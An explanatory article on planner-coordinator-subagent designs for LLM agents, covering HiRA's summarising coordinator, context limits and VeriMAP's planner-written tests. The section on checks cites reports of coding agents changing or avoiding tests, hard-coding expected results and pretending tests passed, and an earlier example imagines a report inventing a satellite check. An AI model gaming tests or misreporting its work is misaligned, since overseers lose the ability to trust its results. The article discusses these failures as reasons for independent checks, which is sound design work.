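# Coordinators that check and summarise subagents' reasoning for a planner in multi-agent LLM systems

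## What the planner, the coordinator and the subagents do

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can only write, but it becomes an agent when other software lets it act on what it writes. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs such as a search engine, a web browser or a Python interpreter. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes some reasoning and makes another call, repeating this until it writes an answer.

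The full record of such a run is its trajectory. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into steps, each consisting of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Xia and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 from their study because the reasoning in those models' trajectories is usually encrypted, so anyone who builds on such a model may be able to read only the tool calls and results.

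An agent's context window is the largest amount of text its model can take in at once. Everything the model is given at a step has to fit, including the instructions, the agent's earlier reasoning and every tool result so far. The four models that Xia and colleagues tested have windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. When a run outgrows the window, the system has to drop some of the text. In Anthropic's research system, the harness cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory beforehand.

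Systems for long tasks often divide the work between a planner and subagents. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) gives ReWOO, which has a planner and workers, as a representative starting point for separating planning from tool use. In such systems, the planner splits a task into subtasks, and a subagent carries out each one in its own context. Some systems add a coordinator between the planner and the subagents, which assigns the subtasks and turns each subagent's trajectory into a short report for the planner.

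### One request, down and back up

Suppose an official asks which of ten reservoirs lost the largest share of its water between 2015 and 2025. The planner writes a separate subtask for each reservoir. The subtask for the Alder reservoir is to find the volume of water in September 2015 and September 2025, calculate the percentage change, and give the sources. Each subtask has to be self-contained because the subagent doesn't receive the planner's earlier reasoning.

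The coordinator reads the subtask and picks a subagent that can do it, whether it needs a quick search, following links through a website, or running code. The coordinator also gives the subagent anything useful from earlier subtasks, such as the address of the water authority's data page.

The subagent now runs two searches that find nothing useful and opens a newspaper article with a rounded figure. It then finds the authority's spreadsheet, notices that the units changed in 2019, converts them, and concludes that the volume fell by 18 per cent. The trajectory includes all of these steps.

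The coordinator then reads the subagent's trajectory and writes a report of a few sentences, giving the conclusion and outlining how the subagent reached it. The harness adds this report to the planner's context, and the planner resumes where it left off. It can accept the 18 per cent, send out a follow-up subtask, or change its plan. Once it has ten figures it accepts, it compares them and answers the official without ever having seen the spreadsheet.

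### Why the planner does not read everything

If each of the ten trajectories runs to 30,000 tokens, the total is 300,000, more than twice what a planner with a 128,000-token window can hold. Ten reports of 500 tokens each would take up 5,000, about 4 per cent of the window. The trajectory lengths are invented, but the limits match those in *HiRA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a three-layer design for web research in which the models had a 128,000-token window and the planner could issue at most ten subtasks. Real runs can be far longer. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem, though that total presumably counts the same text again each time the model rereads it.

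*CoDA* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the arithmetic in general form. Let $H$ be the number of subtasks, $L_{\text{doc}}$ the length of the raw material each one brings in, and $L_{\text{res}}$ the length of the result. A single agent that does everything accumulates a context of about $H \cdot L_{\text{doc}}$. If a separate agent executes each subtask, the planner's context grows only to $H \cdot L_{\text{res}}$, while the executor's stays near $h \cdot L_{\text{doc}}$, where $h$ is the small number of searches inside one subtask. The compute needed to read a context rises roughly with the square of its length, so ten contexts of 30,000 tokens take about a tenth of the compute of one context of 300,000. A coordinator reduces this saving because it also has to read all ten trajectories, though only one at a time.

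A planner with a context window of half a million tokens could read everything the subagents produce. The argument for giving it reports instead would then be that irrelevant detail disturbs its reasoning. Jin and colleagues call this "reasoning disruption". Tool results appear in the middle of a chain of thought, and the model loses track of its reasoning.

Two studies provide decent evidence for something like this. In a test of CoDA, Liu and colleagues increased the number of documents returned by each search from 3 to 30. A competing single-agent system's F1 score, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while CoDA's barely changed. Both systems ran on a model of 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Xia and colleagues tested much larger models and found that they began to fail long before their context windows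 were full. As trajectories grew, the agents increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2 per cent of its runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, in one of these two ways. Among trajectories of similar length, these failures were generally more common when more of the steps were fruitless.

The same study tested delegation as a fix, with a main agent that sends out subtasks and gets back only summaries. Qwen3.5's average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 54.4 to 64.9 per cent, the best result of the seven methods tested. GLM-4.7's rose from 51.8 to 57.5 per cent, the lowest result of the seven, and it did better when the harness dropped old tool results instead. Keeping clutter away from a planner therefore does not require a second agent, and for some models a simpler method works better.

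Studies disagree about whether clutter does harm through its length or its content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the harm to length, since performance dropped even when whitespace replaced the irrelevant text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disagrees, at least for lookup tasks. He hid one statement, which gave a code number for a named object, among up to 32,000 tokens of filler. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the right number 96 to 100 per cent of the time when the filler was neutral, but only 11 to 21 per cent when it consisted of rival statements in the same form, some of which gave a different number for the same object. Whitespace also turned out to be unrepresentative of filler in general. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of it lowered the same model's score from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, while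 neutral text lowered it only to 57.5.

The result comes from small models on an artificial task, and Liu acknowledges that length may still hurt reasoning. If the result carries over, the menus and cookie notices in a raw trajectory should do a planner little harm. The newspaper's rounded figure for Alder and the spreadsheet's figure in the old units would do more, because they compete with the correct one. A good report settles such conflicts before the planner sees them, which gives whoever writes it a fair amount of power.

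### The coordinator's four jobs

A coordinator may assign work, check it, summarise it, and remember things for later.

Assigning a subtask means choosing the subagent and making sure it has what it needs. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants every subtask to have an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

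The coordinator checks whether the subagent did what the subtask required and whether its evidence supports its conclusion, and gives a pass or a fail with reasons. It summarises the subagent's trajectory in a report. It also stores facts and the addresses of sources, so that the subagent for the tenth reservoir doesn't have to search for the spreadsheet that the first one found.

A model can summarise a trajectory without checking it. The two tasks are easily confused because both require reading the trajectory, but an instruction to condense sets no test that the trajectory can fail. A trajectory with a mistake in the middle still yields a tidy summary, possibly with the mistake hidden. The coordinator's prompt in HiRA addresses the model as a "Summarization Agent" and has no pass-or-fail step, yet Jin and colleagues write that the mechanism lets the planner verify the logic of the reasoning.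 Other designers give the two tasks separate prompts. In *HELENA* (2026), another multi-agent system, the verifier's prompt tells it to check a candidate answer against the task's constraints and the available evidence and to raise only grounded issues. The summariser's prompt tells it to merge several candidates into one proposal and add no unsupported claims.

### Two layers or three

Most of the systems described so far have no coordinator between the planner and the subagents. In Anthropic's design, the lead agent communicates directly with the subagents, usually three to five at a time, and each subagent condenses its own findings. Another agent adds citations at the end. CoDA also has no coordinator, and its executor writes its own short result. In these systems, the agent that did the work writes the report with the whole trajectory in its context. However, it may also repeat its own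 mistakes, such as misreading the units for 2019, without realising they are wrong.

A coordinator adds a second reader that might notice problems in a subagent's reasoning, but it also adds a second round of rewriting, and each round can lose or distort information. Anthropic compares this problem to a "game of telephone" and recommends that subagents save bulky output to files and pass along a reference instead.

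A coordinator that rereads every trajectory would also add to token use, which is already high in multi-agent systems. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. The two-layer system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal research test. Anthropic attributes this mostly to several agents using more tokens on the problem, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting the hierarchy itself.

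The names of these components are a poor guide to what they do. In *SciAgent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the top-level "Coordinator Agent" decides whether a problem belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry and routes it to a group of specialised agents. Reviewer agents within the group do the checking, and a mathematical solution has to pass a set number of reviews. In *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a central planner coordinates the other agents, a separate reporter agent gathers their evidence into a document with references, and a "tracer" keeps the full trajectories for audit. It is more useful to judge such a system by which component reads the trajectory and what that component can do if it finds a mistake there.

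### Three things that can go wrong separately

When the planner receives the report on Alder, three questions are open: whether the conclusion is true, whether the subagent's reasoning supports it, and whether the report describes that reasoning accurately. A yes to one makes a yes to the others more likely, but the answer to any one can be no while the other two are yes. Suppose that Alder did lose 18 per cent of its water.

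- The water authority misprinted its 2025 figure. The subagent copies both numbers correctly, does the sum correctly and gets 28 per cent, and the report describes exactly that. Only the conclusion is wrong.
- The subagent compares a volume from April 2015 with one from September 2025. Reservoirs drop every summer, so this is no way to measure a ten-year change, but by luck the answer comes out at 18 per cent. The report gives both months. Only the reasoning is bad.
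- The subagent compares the two Septembers, as it should, and gets 18 per cent. The report adds that satellite measurements confirmed the figure. The trajectory contains no such search. Only the report is false.

A checker needs different material to catch each failure. Catching the misprint requires a second source from outside the system, and catching the invented satellite check requires comparing the report with the trajectory. An alert planner could spot the mismatched months from the report as it stands. If the coordinator had instead written that the subagent "compared the volumes for 2015 and 2025", the statement would have been true, but the planner could not have seen from it that the months differed.

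The planner usually has only the report. Can it verify the reasoning behind the report from that text, or only judge whether the account sounds right?

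## How the HiRA system assigns subtasks and summarises reasoning

HiRA is a good test of this question because its designers claim that the planner can verify reasoning from a report, and they published the prompts that produce the reports. Jin, Li and colleagues described the system in *Decoupled Planning and Execution*, released in July 2025 and revised in October. The planner and the subagents run on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The coordinator runs on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general instruction-following model of the same size. The coordinator does all its work using three prompts: one for choosing a subagent, one for summarising that subagent's work and saving what may be useful later, and one for selecting saved material for the next subagent.

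### From the planner to a subagent

HiRA's planner delegates subtasks while reasoning, by writing each instruction between a pair of subtask markers. The harness passes the instruction to the coordinator and later inserts the coordinator's report between a second pair of markers, so the report becomes part of the planner's chain of thought.

The planner can delegate at most ten times. Jin and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 15 and found that scores rose and then fell as the limit increased. They attributed the fall to inefficient plans. If the planner sent out one subtask for each of the ten reservoirs in the official's question, it would have no delegations left to query any of the answers. To be able to query one, it would have to cover more than one reservoir in some subtasks.

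The coordinator gives each subtask to one of four subagents:

- The simple search agent turns the subtask into a few search queries, runs them, and answers from the documents that come back.
- The deep search agent searches and also follows links from page to page. It is an existing system called WebThinker, which Jin and colleagues adopted directly.
- The computational agent writes and runs Python code, which lets it calculate, read files and fetch web pages.
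- The multimodal agent sends images, audio and video to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and reasons about the replies.

Jin and colleagues treat the choice of subagent as classification. The coordinator receives one subtask and a description of each subagent, and it returns the name of one subagent and a reason for choosing it. They prompt it to consider which skills the subtask requires and how hard it is, including whether a simple fact is enough and how much time each subagent would take. It should choose the lowest-cost subagent that can complete the subtask.

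This rule saves computation on easy subtasks. Jin and colleagues give it as one of two reasons why HiRA takes about as long as single-agent systems, the other being that its subagents make fewer tool calls. But the coordinator has to guess a subtask's difficulty before any agent has looked at the material. The Alder subtask looks like a lookup of two numbers, which suggests using the simple search agent. That agent might well return the newspaper's rounded figure, when the subtask requires opening the spreadsheet and noticing the change of units. HiRA's coordinator does not reconsider its choice after seeing the result, so the planner has to notice that the answer is poor and assign another subtask.

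The planner needs to know very little about the subagents. When Jin and colleagues gave it no description of them, performance was comparable. A designer could therefore add a fifth subagent by describing it only to the coordinator.

Later systems route work in quite different ways. In *STACKPLANNER*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave planning and routing to one central agent, which they call the coordinator although it does the job of a planner. At each turn it chooses to plan, delegate, revise its memory or finish. To delegate, it names a subagent and describes the task, and it can also put a question to a human. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward for a delegation depends only on the final answer, because the only other reward applies to memory revisions, so sending a subtask to the wrong subagent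 isn't penalised if the answer is still right. Over five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, the trained agent averaged 52.5 and the untrained one 48.2, but this comparison covers the training as a whole, so the gain can't be credited to better routing.

Other designers fix some or all of the routing in advance. The coordinator in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a trip-planning system, gives each executor one day of the journey, with a city, a role such as departure or transit, and a suggested budget. Together, the suggested budgets can't exceed the traveller's total. Because the work is divided by day, the coordinator never has to match a task to a skill. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes a middle layer that assigns subtasks to types of robot according to their skills, and a lower layer that writes a formal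 planning problem for each robot. In Li and colleagues' SciAgent, the top agent considers both a problem's subject and the kind of reasoning it needs (symbolic, numerical or conceptual). A fixed rule can't adapt to an odd request, but anyone reading the log can see at once whether the system followed it. HiRA's coordinator makes a judgement each time, and with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at 0.7, the same subtask may go to different subagents on different runs.

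### How the coordinator condenses a trajectory

When the subagent finishes, the coordinator condenses the trajectory, which Jin and colleagues call reasoning distillation. They split it into two factors, with the reasoning first and the conclusion second. In simplified symbols:

$$P(R, C \mid T, s) = P(R \mid T, s) \cdot P(C \mid R, T, s)$$

Here $s$ is the subtask, $T$ is the subagent's trajectory, $R$ is the short account of the reasoning, and $C$ is the conclusion. The left side is the probability that the coordinator writes this account and conclusion, given the subtask and trajectory. The first factor on the right is the probability of the account, and the second is the probability of the conclusion once the account is written.

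The equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability and holds for any two pieces of text, whatever their quality. It describes an order of writing in which the coordinator writes its account first and then uses it to write the conclusion, so an error in the account can carry over. No term in the equation measures whether $R$ matches $T$ or whether the reasoning in $T$ was sound.

HiRA's summarising prompt gives the coordinator the subtask and the subagent's "reasoning chain", with instructions to write a "structured summary". The part meant for the planner should have two concise fields. The first should outline the "necessary reasoning steps in logical order", including key actions, searches and findings, and the second should give the final answer.

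For Alder, a coordinator that followed these instructions well might write:

> Reasoning process: Found the water authority's spreadsheet, read the volumes for September 2015 and September 2025, converted them to the same units, and calculated the change.
>
> Final conclusion: The Alder reservoir lost 18 per cent of its water between 2015 and 2025.

This is a decent report, and everything in it is true. It leaves out the two searches that found nothing and the newspaper figure that disagreed. Given its instructions, the coordinator was right to omit them, because none was a necessary step. The "logical order" may also differ from the order of events. A subagent might guess the answer first and then look for a source that agrees with it, but the coordinator could describe that run as a search followed by a finding, and the planner would have no way to tell.

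HiRA's distillation prompt doesn't ask for traceability, though a designer can easily ask for it. *HELENA*, for example, tells its reasoning agent to produce a complete and traceable process without skipping important intermediate steps. The two prompts aren't directly comparable, because *HELENA*'s instruction applies to an agent's own reasoning and not to a summary of another agent's.

The prompt includes no check of the work and has no field for doubts, conflicts between sources, or the subagent's failed attempts. A careful coordinator might mention these anyway. The simple search agent is told to state plainly when it finds no valid information, and the coordinator would probably pass that on because it would be the conclusion. The coordinator is more likely to leave out a smaller doubt. For example, if the subagent wrote that it was unsure whether the 2015 figure was in the old units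 and then went ahead, the coordinator has no instruction to keep the remark.

It is also somewhat unclear what the coordinator reads. The computational agent's code results appear in its chain of reasoning, so the coordinator receives them with that reasoning. The simple search agent receives documents in its prompt and then writes an answer. If the harness passes on only what that agent wrote, the coordinator summarises the answer without seeing the documents.

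### What the subagents remember

In the same reply, the coordinator writes entries for a memory that all the subagents share. Some entries are facts that look useful for later subtasks. Each fact must have a source, which can be an exact web address, the name of a document, or the label "Model Inference" for something the subagent worked out itself. If the coordinator finds no valid source, it must write that none was specified. The other entries are resources, each a description paired with a web address or the name of a variable in the code.

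After the Alder subtask, the memory might hold the two September volumes, with the spreadsheet's address as their source, and an entry for the spreadsheet. Before the next subtask, the coordinator selects the entries directly related to it and passes at most five to the subagent.

The next subagent thus receives the source of a fact, but the planner's two fields do not require one. The simple search agent's prompt requires it to cite page titles and addresses, but the coordinator can leave them out of the report. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent* (2025) describes a summariser that must include a citation marker for each source document in every summary, and the agent that reads these summaries also writes the final answer. HiRA's coordinator already collects sources for the memory, so sending them to the planner as well would have been a small change.

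The memory prompts also require more checking than the coordinator can do. It may list only resources that are "verified" and accessible, and when it selects entries it must exclude unverified information and suspicious web addresses. But neither prompt gives it a tool to open web pages, so it can only judge from the text whether an address looks right. Subagents are told that the facts in memory may not be comprehensive, but not that they may be wrong.

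Another rule tells the coordinator to remove memories of failed attempts and "negative experiences". This leaves more room for useful facts, but subagents may then repeat each other's failures. If the water authority's search page is broken, for example, the second subagent may waste the same ten minutes on it as the first. StackPlanner's central agent can also delete unproductive work from its memory, but it keeps a short record of why the work failed and uses this to guide what comes next. Zhang and colleagues found that removing this whole form of memory management lowered F1 scores on all four tests, by 2.7 to 5.7 points. They did not test the record of failures separately, so its contribution is unknown.

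### The claim that the planner can verify the reasoning

The claim that distillation lets the planner "verify the logical validity of the reasoning pathway" has some merit. A planner that receives the steps as well as the answer can reject reasoning that makes no sense, which it could not do if it received only "18 per cent". For instance, if the report gives both dates, the planner can catch a mistaken comparison of April with September. In the paper's one worked case, about the distances between Asian capitals, the planner questions a wrong result and asks for the calculation again.

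The planner reads only the coordinator's version of the subagent's reasoning, and the coordinator is prompted to select the necessary steps, put them in logical order and be brief. These instructions make the account easy to follow, but they also remove much of what a sceptical reader would look for, such as an abandoned search, a conflicting source, or a number that changed between steps. The planner can check whether the remaining steps are consistent, but not whether the subagent took them, because it has neither the trajectory nor any tool for inspecting it.

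The word "verify" would fit better if some component compared the account of the subagent's work with the work itself before the planner saw it. The manager in *HiRS-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite images, does roughly this. It routes each part of a task to a specialist agent, then verifies the intermediate result against constraints specific to the field. HiRA summarises the subagent's conclusion for the planner without such a check.

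### The scores, and what they measure

Jin and colleagues tested HiRA on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants that need several steps of reasoning and searching. On the questions without an attached file, HiRA got 42.5 per cent right, compared with 36.2 per cent for WebThinker working alone and 30.7 per cent for ReAct, which has one model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. All three ran on QwQ-32B, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each final answer matched the correct one. The scores date from 2025 and from 32-billion-parameter models, so they are of interest as a comparison between designs.

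The percentages are consistent with a set of 127 questions, the number Zhang and colleagues also give for their GAIA test. On that count, HiRA answered 54 correctly, WebThinker 46 and ReAct 39. If the HiRA and WebThinker scores are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about six percentage points, which is as large as HiRA's eight-question lead.

The hierarchy also looks less important when the results are split by question type. Of the 127 questions, 103 needed only text, and HiRA answered 46 of these correctly, compared with WebThinker's 42. On the other 24, which needed skills such as reading images, HiRA answered 8 correctly and WebThinker 4, but WebThinker had no tool for images. When Jin and colleagues removed HiRA's multimodal agent, its score fell to 36.2 per cent, the same as WebThinker's. ReAct is a fairer comparison because it had the same tools as HiRA,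 and HiRA answered 15 more questions correctly than ReAct.

On the other tests the leads were mostly small. HiRA beat WebThinker by 54.5 to 52.5 per cent on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information by moving through websites, and by 81.5 to 78.0 per cent on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 14.2 per cent to ReAct's 13.8, a difference of two questions in 500. The GAIA results support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the design helps most on complex tasks, but the gain almost disappears on Humanity's Last Exam, which is the harder test.

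Plan-and-Solve, which writes a whole plan at the start and carries it out step by step, is a more revealing comparison. Jin and colleagues gave it the same four subagents and had a model choose the best one for each step, but it scored only 18.9 per cent on the GAIA questions. The two systems differ in other ways too, including the memory, but the size of the gap suggests that a planner gains a lot from reading each result before deciding what to do next. The gain could be just as large if the planner accepted each report without checking it.

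HiRA also produced shorter reasoning than WebThinker and made fewer tool calls. Length here counts only the tokens that the models write, so it excludes the trajectories that the coordinator reads.

Jin and colleagues measured what the coordinator contributes by removing parts of it and rerunning the tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Full system | Without "reasoning transfer" | Without memory |
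|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, no attached file | 42.5 | 33.9 | 37.8 |
| GAIA, attached file | 42.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| WebWalkerQA | 54.5 | 44.5 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| SimpleQA | 81.5 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Mean of the five | 47.0 | 40.4 | 42.4 |

Jin and colleagues report a mean of 44.9 for the full system, but its five scores average 47.0. The means for the reduced versions are correct. The error understates the coordinator's usefulness, because removing reasoning transfer lowered the mean by 6.6 points, not 4.5.

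Removing the memory lowered the score most on questions with an attached file, by more than ten points. That makes sense if the memory mainly passes file paths and addresses between subagents. However, there are few file questions. The scores are consistent with a set of 38, in which case the drop would be four questions.

Removing reasoning transfer lowered the score on every test. Across all five, the system answered about 60 fewer questions correctly out of roughly a thousand, more than chance would easily explain. It is unclear what was removed, because the paper uses the term in two ways. In the description of the coordinator's prompts, "reasoning transfer" means choosing a subagent, and distillation is a separate process. In the overview, the term covers what passes between the planner and the subagents in both directions. Jin and colleagues also do not explain what replaced reasoning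 transfer in the test. The planner might have chosen the subagents itself, or it might have received raw trajectories or conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

HiRA's score on SimpleQA fell to 9.5 per cent with both search agents removed, but was still 76.5 per cent without reasoning transfer, so most of the factual subtasks in the latter test must have reached an agent that could search. If that test did remove routing, whatever replaced it still matched searches to suitable agents fairly well. This is some evidence against a random choice of subagent, although a planner with ten attempts could recover from several bad picks. The scores don't show whether distillation was still running.

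The results table has no separate row for distillation, so the 33.9 per cent on GAIA isn't evidence that summarising the reasoning helps. Even a clean test of distillation wouldn't settle the claim about verification, because summaries might help the planner simply by being short. Jin and colleagues scored only final answers and did not measure how often the planner catches a subagent's errors. Final answers are a poor substitute for that measure, because a planner can accept faulty reasoning and still be right by luck, or catch a mistake and fail because it has no subtasks left to fix it.

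## Checking a subagent's work before summarising it

HiRA's coordinator summarises a trajectory without checking it first. A designer can add a check that the harness runs after the subagent finishes and before the coordinator writes its report. The harness sends the subtask, the planner's requirements and the trajectory to a checker, which can be a program or a model with its own prompt and a fresh context. If the work passes, the coordinator writes the report. If it fails, the harness returns the reasons to the subagent for another attempt. After a set number of failures, the harness reports to the planner that the subtask failed.

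The coordinator has to check a subagent's work before summarising it, because the check needs details that a summary leaves out. The harness should enforce this order so that the planner never receives a summary that presents failed work as having passed.

Writing the requirements before the work starts also helps, because a test written afterwards can easily end up fitting whatever the subagent produced.

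### What each kind of check can catch

The strongest checks run a program. A few lines of code can recalculate Alder's percentage from the two volumes, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result. But the code checks only what its author thought of, and an agent may interfere with it. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that coding agents sometimes avoid or change the tests, hard-code the expected results, or pretend that the tests passed. So the harness should run the tests itself and keep them where the subagent can't edit them.

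A proof checker is stricter still, because it covers every possible input, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs someone tried. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, a model can write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A small piece of trusted software then checks every step of the proof. Yao found that GPT-5.4 could write both the program and a valid proof for 95.0 per cent of 423 specifications when allowed 50 model calls on each. This makes proof a realistic option for small, well-defined pieces of code. A proof doesn't help if the specification misstates what the user wanted, and some tasks, such as finding out how much water a reservoir held, can't be formally specified.

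Programs are also poor at checking explanations. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a solution with a planted error. The text misstates a rule, but the numbers come from the correct one. The solution passes every deterministic check, and only some of the model judges detect the error.

When no calculation can settle a claim, the next best check is to compare it with its source. For Alder, the checker would open the tool result behind the claim that the reservoir held 400 million cubic metres in September 2015 and see whether the two agree. A program can search for the number, but it usually takes a model to judge whether the number belongs to the right reservoir, month and unit. This check catches invented and misquoted figures, but it can't detect the water authority's own misprint or show that the subagent missed a better source.

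The checker should be given a narrow question. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images, where the image serves as the source. When asked whether a proposed answer was correct, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong answers on average. The researchers then applied a more specific check to the accepted answers. The model identified the smallest visible difference between the answer and a rival one, and a fresh copy examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. A fixed rule turned the copy's observation into a verdict. This check overturned 23.9 per cent of the accepted wrong answers and 12.1 per cent of the accepted right ones, so it did discriminate between them, but most of the wrong answers survived. For Alder, the equivalent is to ask which unit the spreadsheet gives for 2015 rather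 than whether 18 per cent is right.

Repeating the subtask is a weaker check. A second subagent receives the same instruction but not the first one's answer, and the harness compares the two results. This catches random slips, such as a miscopied digit, fairly well, and the coordinator can look for the error where the results disagree. However, it roughly doubles the computation for the subtask, and both subagents may go wrong in the same way. When the models in *Verification Mirage* answered a question again without seeing their original wrong answer, they gave the same error or a compatible one in 79.0 per cent of cases.

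The weakest check is to have a model read the steps and judge them, because a pass is only another model's opinion. However, it is the only one of these checks that covers the reasoning as a whole, including a comparison of April with September or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The ranking is by how strong the evidence from a pass is, and the checks that give the strongest evidence tend to cover the least.

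### VeriMAP: tests written by the planner

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes both the instruction and the tests for each subtask. The paper calls these tests verification functions.

VeriMAP's planner first lays out all the subtasks and records which ones need the results of others. For each subtask it also names the inputs and outputs. The subagent has to return its result as JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that later subtasks and tests can refer to a field by name instead of searching through prose. For Alder, the planner might require an output like this:

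```json
{
  "month_start": "2015-09",
  "month_end": "2025-09",
  "volume_start": 400,
  "volume_end": 328,
  "unit": "million cubic metres",
  "loss_percent": 18,
  "source": "water authority spreadsheet"
}
```

It could then write two tests in Python:

```python
assert outputs["month_start"][-2:] == outputs["month_end"][-2:]

change = outputs["volume_start"] - outputs["volume_end"]
loss = 100 * change / outputs["volume_start"]
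assert abs(loss - outputs["loss_percent"]) < 0.5
```

The first test fails if the two months differ, and the second fails if the percentage doesn't follow from the volumes. A third test, written in plain language, might require the source to be the water authority and not a news report. VeriMAP gives plain-language tests to a model that has the same tools as the subagents and tells it to use those tools to verify every claim.

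The coordinator in VeriMAP is an ordinary program that takes the subtasks in order, gives each subagent the earlier outputs it needs, and runs the tests. A result must pass every test. If it fails, the subagent tries again with its previous output and an error trace from Python or an explanation of the failure from the model. The default retry limit is three, which in the published pseudocode means three attempts in total. If the last attempt fails, the planner receives the old plan and the inputs and outputs around the failure. It then writes a new plan, and the work restarts from the beginning. By default, the system gives up after five rounds of planning.

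Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with two similar systems, one with no checking and one with a generic checker, a model that judged each output against the subtask's instruction. All three used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the subagents. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for these systems and for GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools.

| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | No checking | Generic checker | Planner-written tests |
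|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programming) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP, with its planner-written tests, scored highest on all five benchmarks, and its lead over the generic checker on the 500 Olympiads problems is far too large to be chance. BigCodeBench-Hard has only 74 problems, and the lead there is nine problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because the other two systems also lacked the named and structured outputs. Much of the benefit also came from replanning. When limited to one plan, VeriMAP scored 32.0 per cent on Olympiads and 31.1 per cent on BigCodeBench-Hard.

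On Olympiads, VeriMAP solved only two more problems than GPT-4.1 alone. The checks made a team of weak subagents about as good as the strong model that planned for it. That is useful if the weak model is much cheaper, but it isn't evidence that checking makes a system better than its best model.

One Olympiads problem illustrates how a planner-written test can help. It gives the equation $(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$ and asks whether some value of $x$ is never a solution, whatever the value of $a$. Solving for $a$ gives

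$$a = -\frac{x^4 + x^3 - 2x^2}{x^4 - 3x^2 - 4}$$

The denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, but only $x = 2$ is correct. At $x = -2$ the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every $a$. Subagents in both systems wrongly included $x = -2$. The generic checker had only the result of the previous step and accepted the wrong answer. In VeriMAP, the planner had arranged for the final subtask to receive the original equation and had written a Python test that used it, so the test failed and the subagent corrected its answer.

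VeriMAP's advantage disappeared on MultiHopRAG when the planner was a different model. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, the generic checker's system scored 65.8 per cent and VeriMAP 55.8. With Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 79.0 and 64.6, and even the system with no checking scored 74.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem when a model is already good at the task. That fits Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 84.4 alone, but not o3, which scored 31.8. Another possible reason is that a planner can test little with code when the questions are about news articles. In the GPT-4.1 system, the average question had 7.36 plain-language tests and only 0.25 in Python, so a pass depended on several fallible judgements by a small model.

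### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Xu and colleagues also counted how often each system passed a wrong answer or failed a correct one. These rates appear to be shares of all tasks, because on BigCodeBench-Hard the generic checker's wrong passes (71.6 per cent) and its system's correct answers (28.4 per cent) add up to 100 per cent. One HumanEval figure doesn't fit this reading, so what follows is approximate.

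On that reading, the generic checker passed all 53 of the wrong programs on BigCodeBench-Hard. The planner-written tests passed only 17 of 44 wrong programs, but they also failed 16 of the 30 correct ones. Requiring a program to pass every test makes such failures likely. VeriMAP ran about 16 tests per problem here. If each test had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing a correct program, the chance that at least one would fail it would be $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28 per cent. Xu and colleagues mention weighting the tests by importance as a possible alternative.

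On Olympiads, about 59 per cent of VeriMAP's final answers were wrong, and nearly all of these had passed their tests. Only about 42 per cent of the answers that passed were correct. These figures understate what the tests achieved, since they leave out mistakes that a test caught and a subagent then fixed. They still matter to a planner, which has to decide how far to trust an answer that passed.

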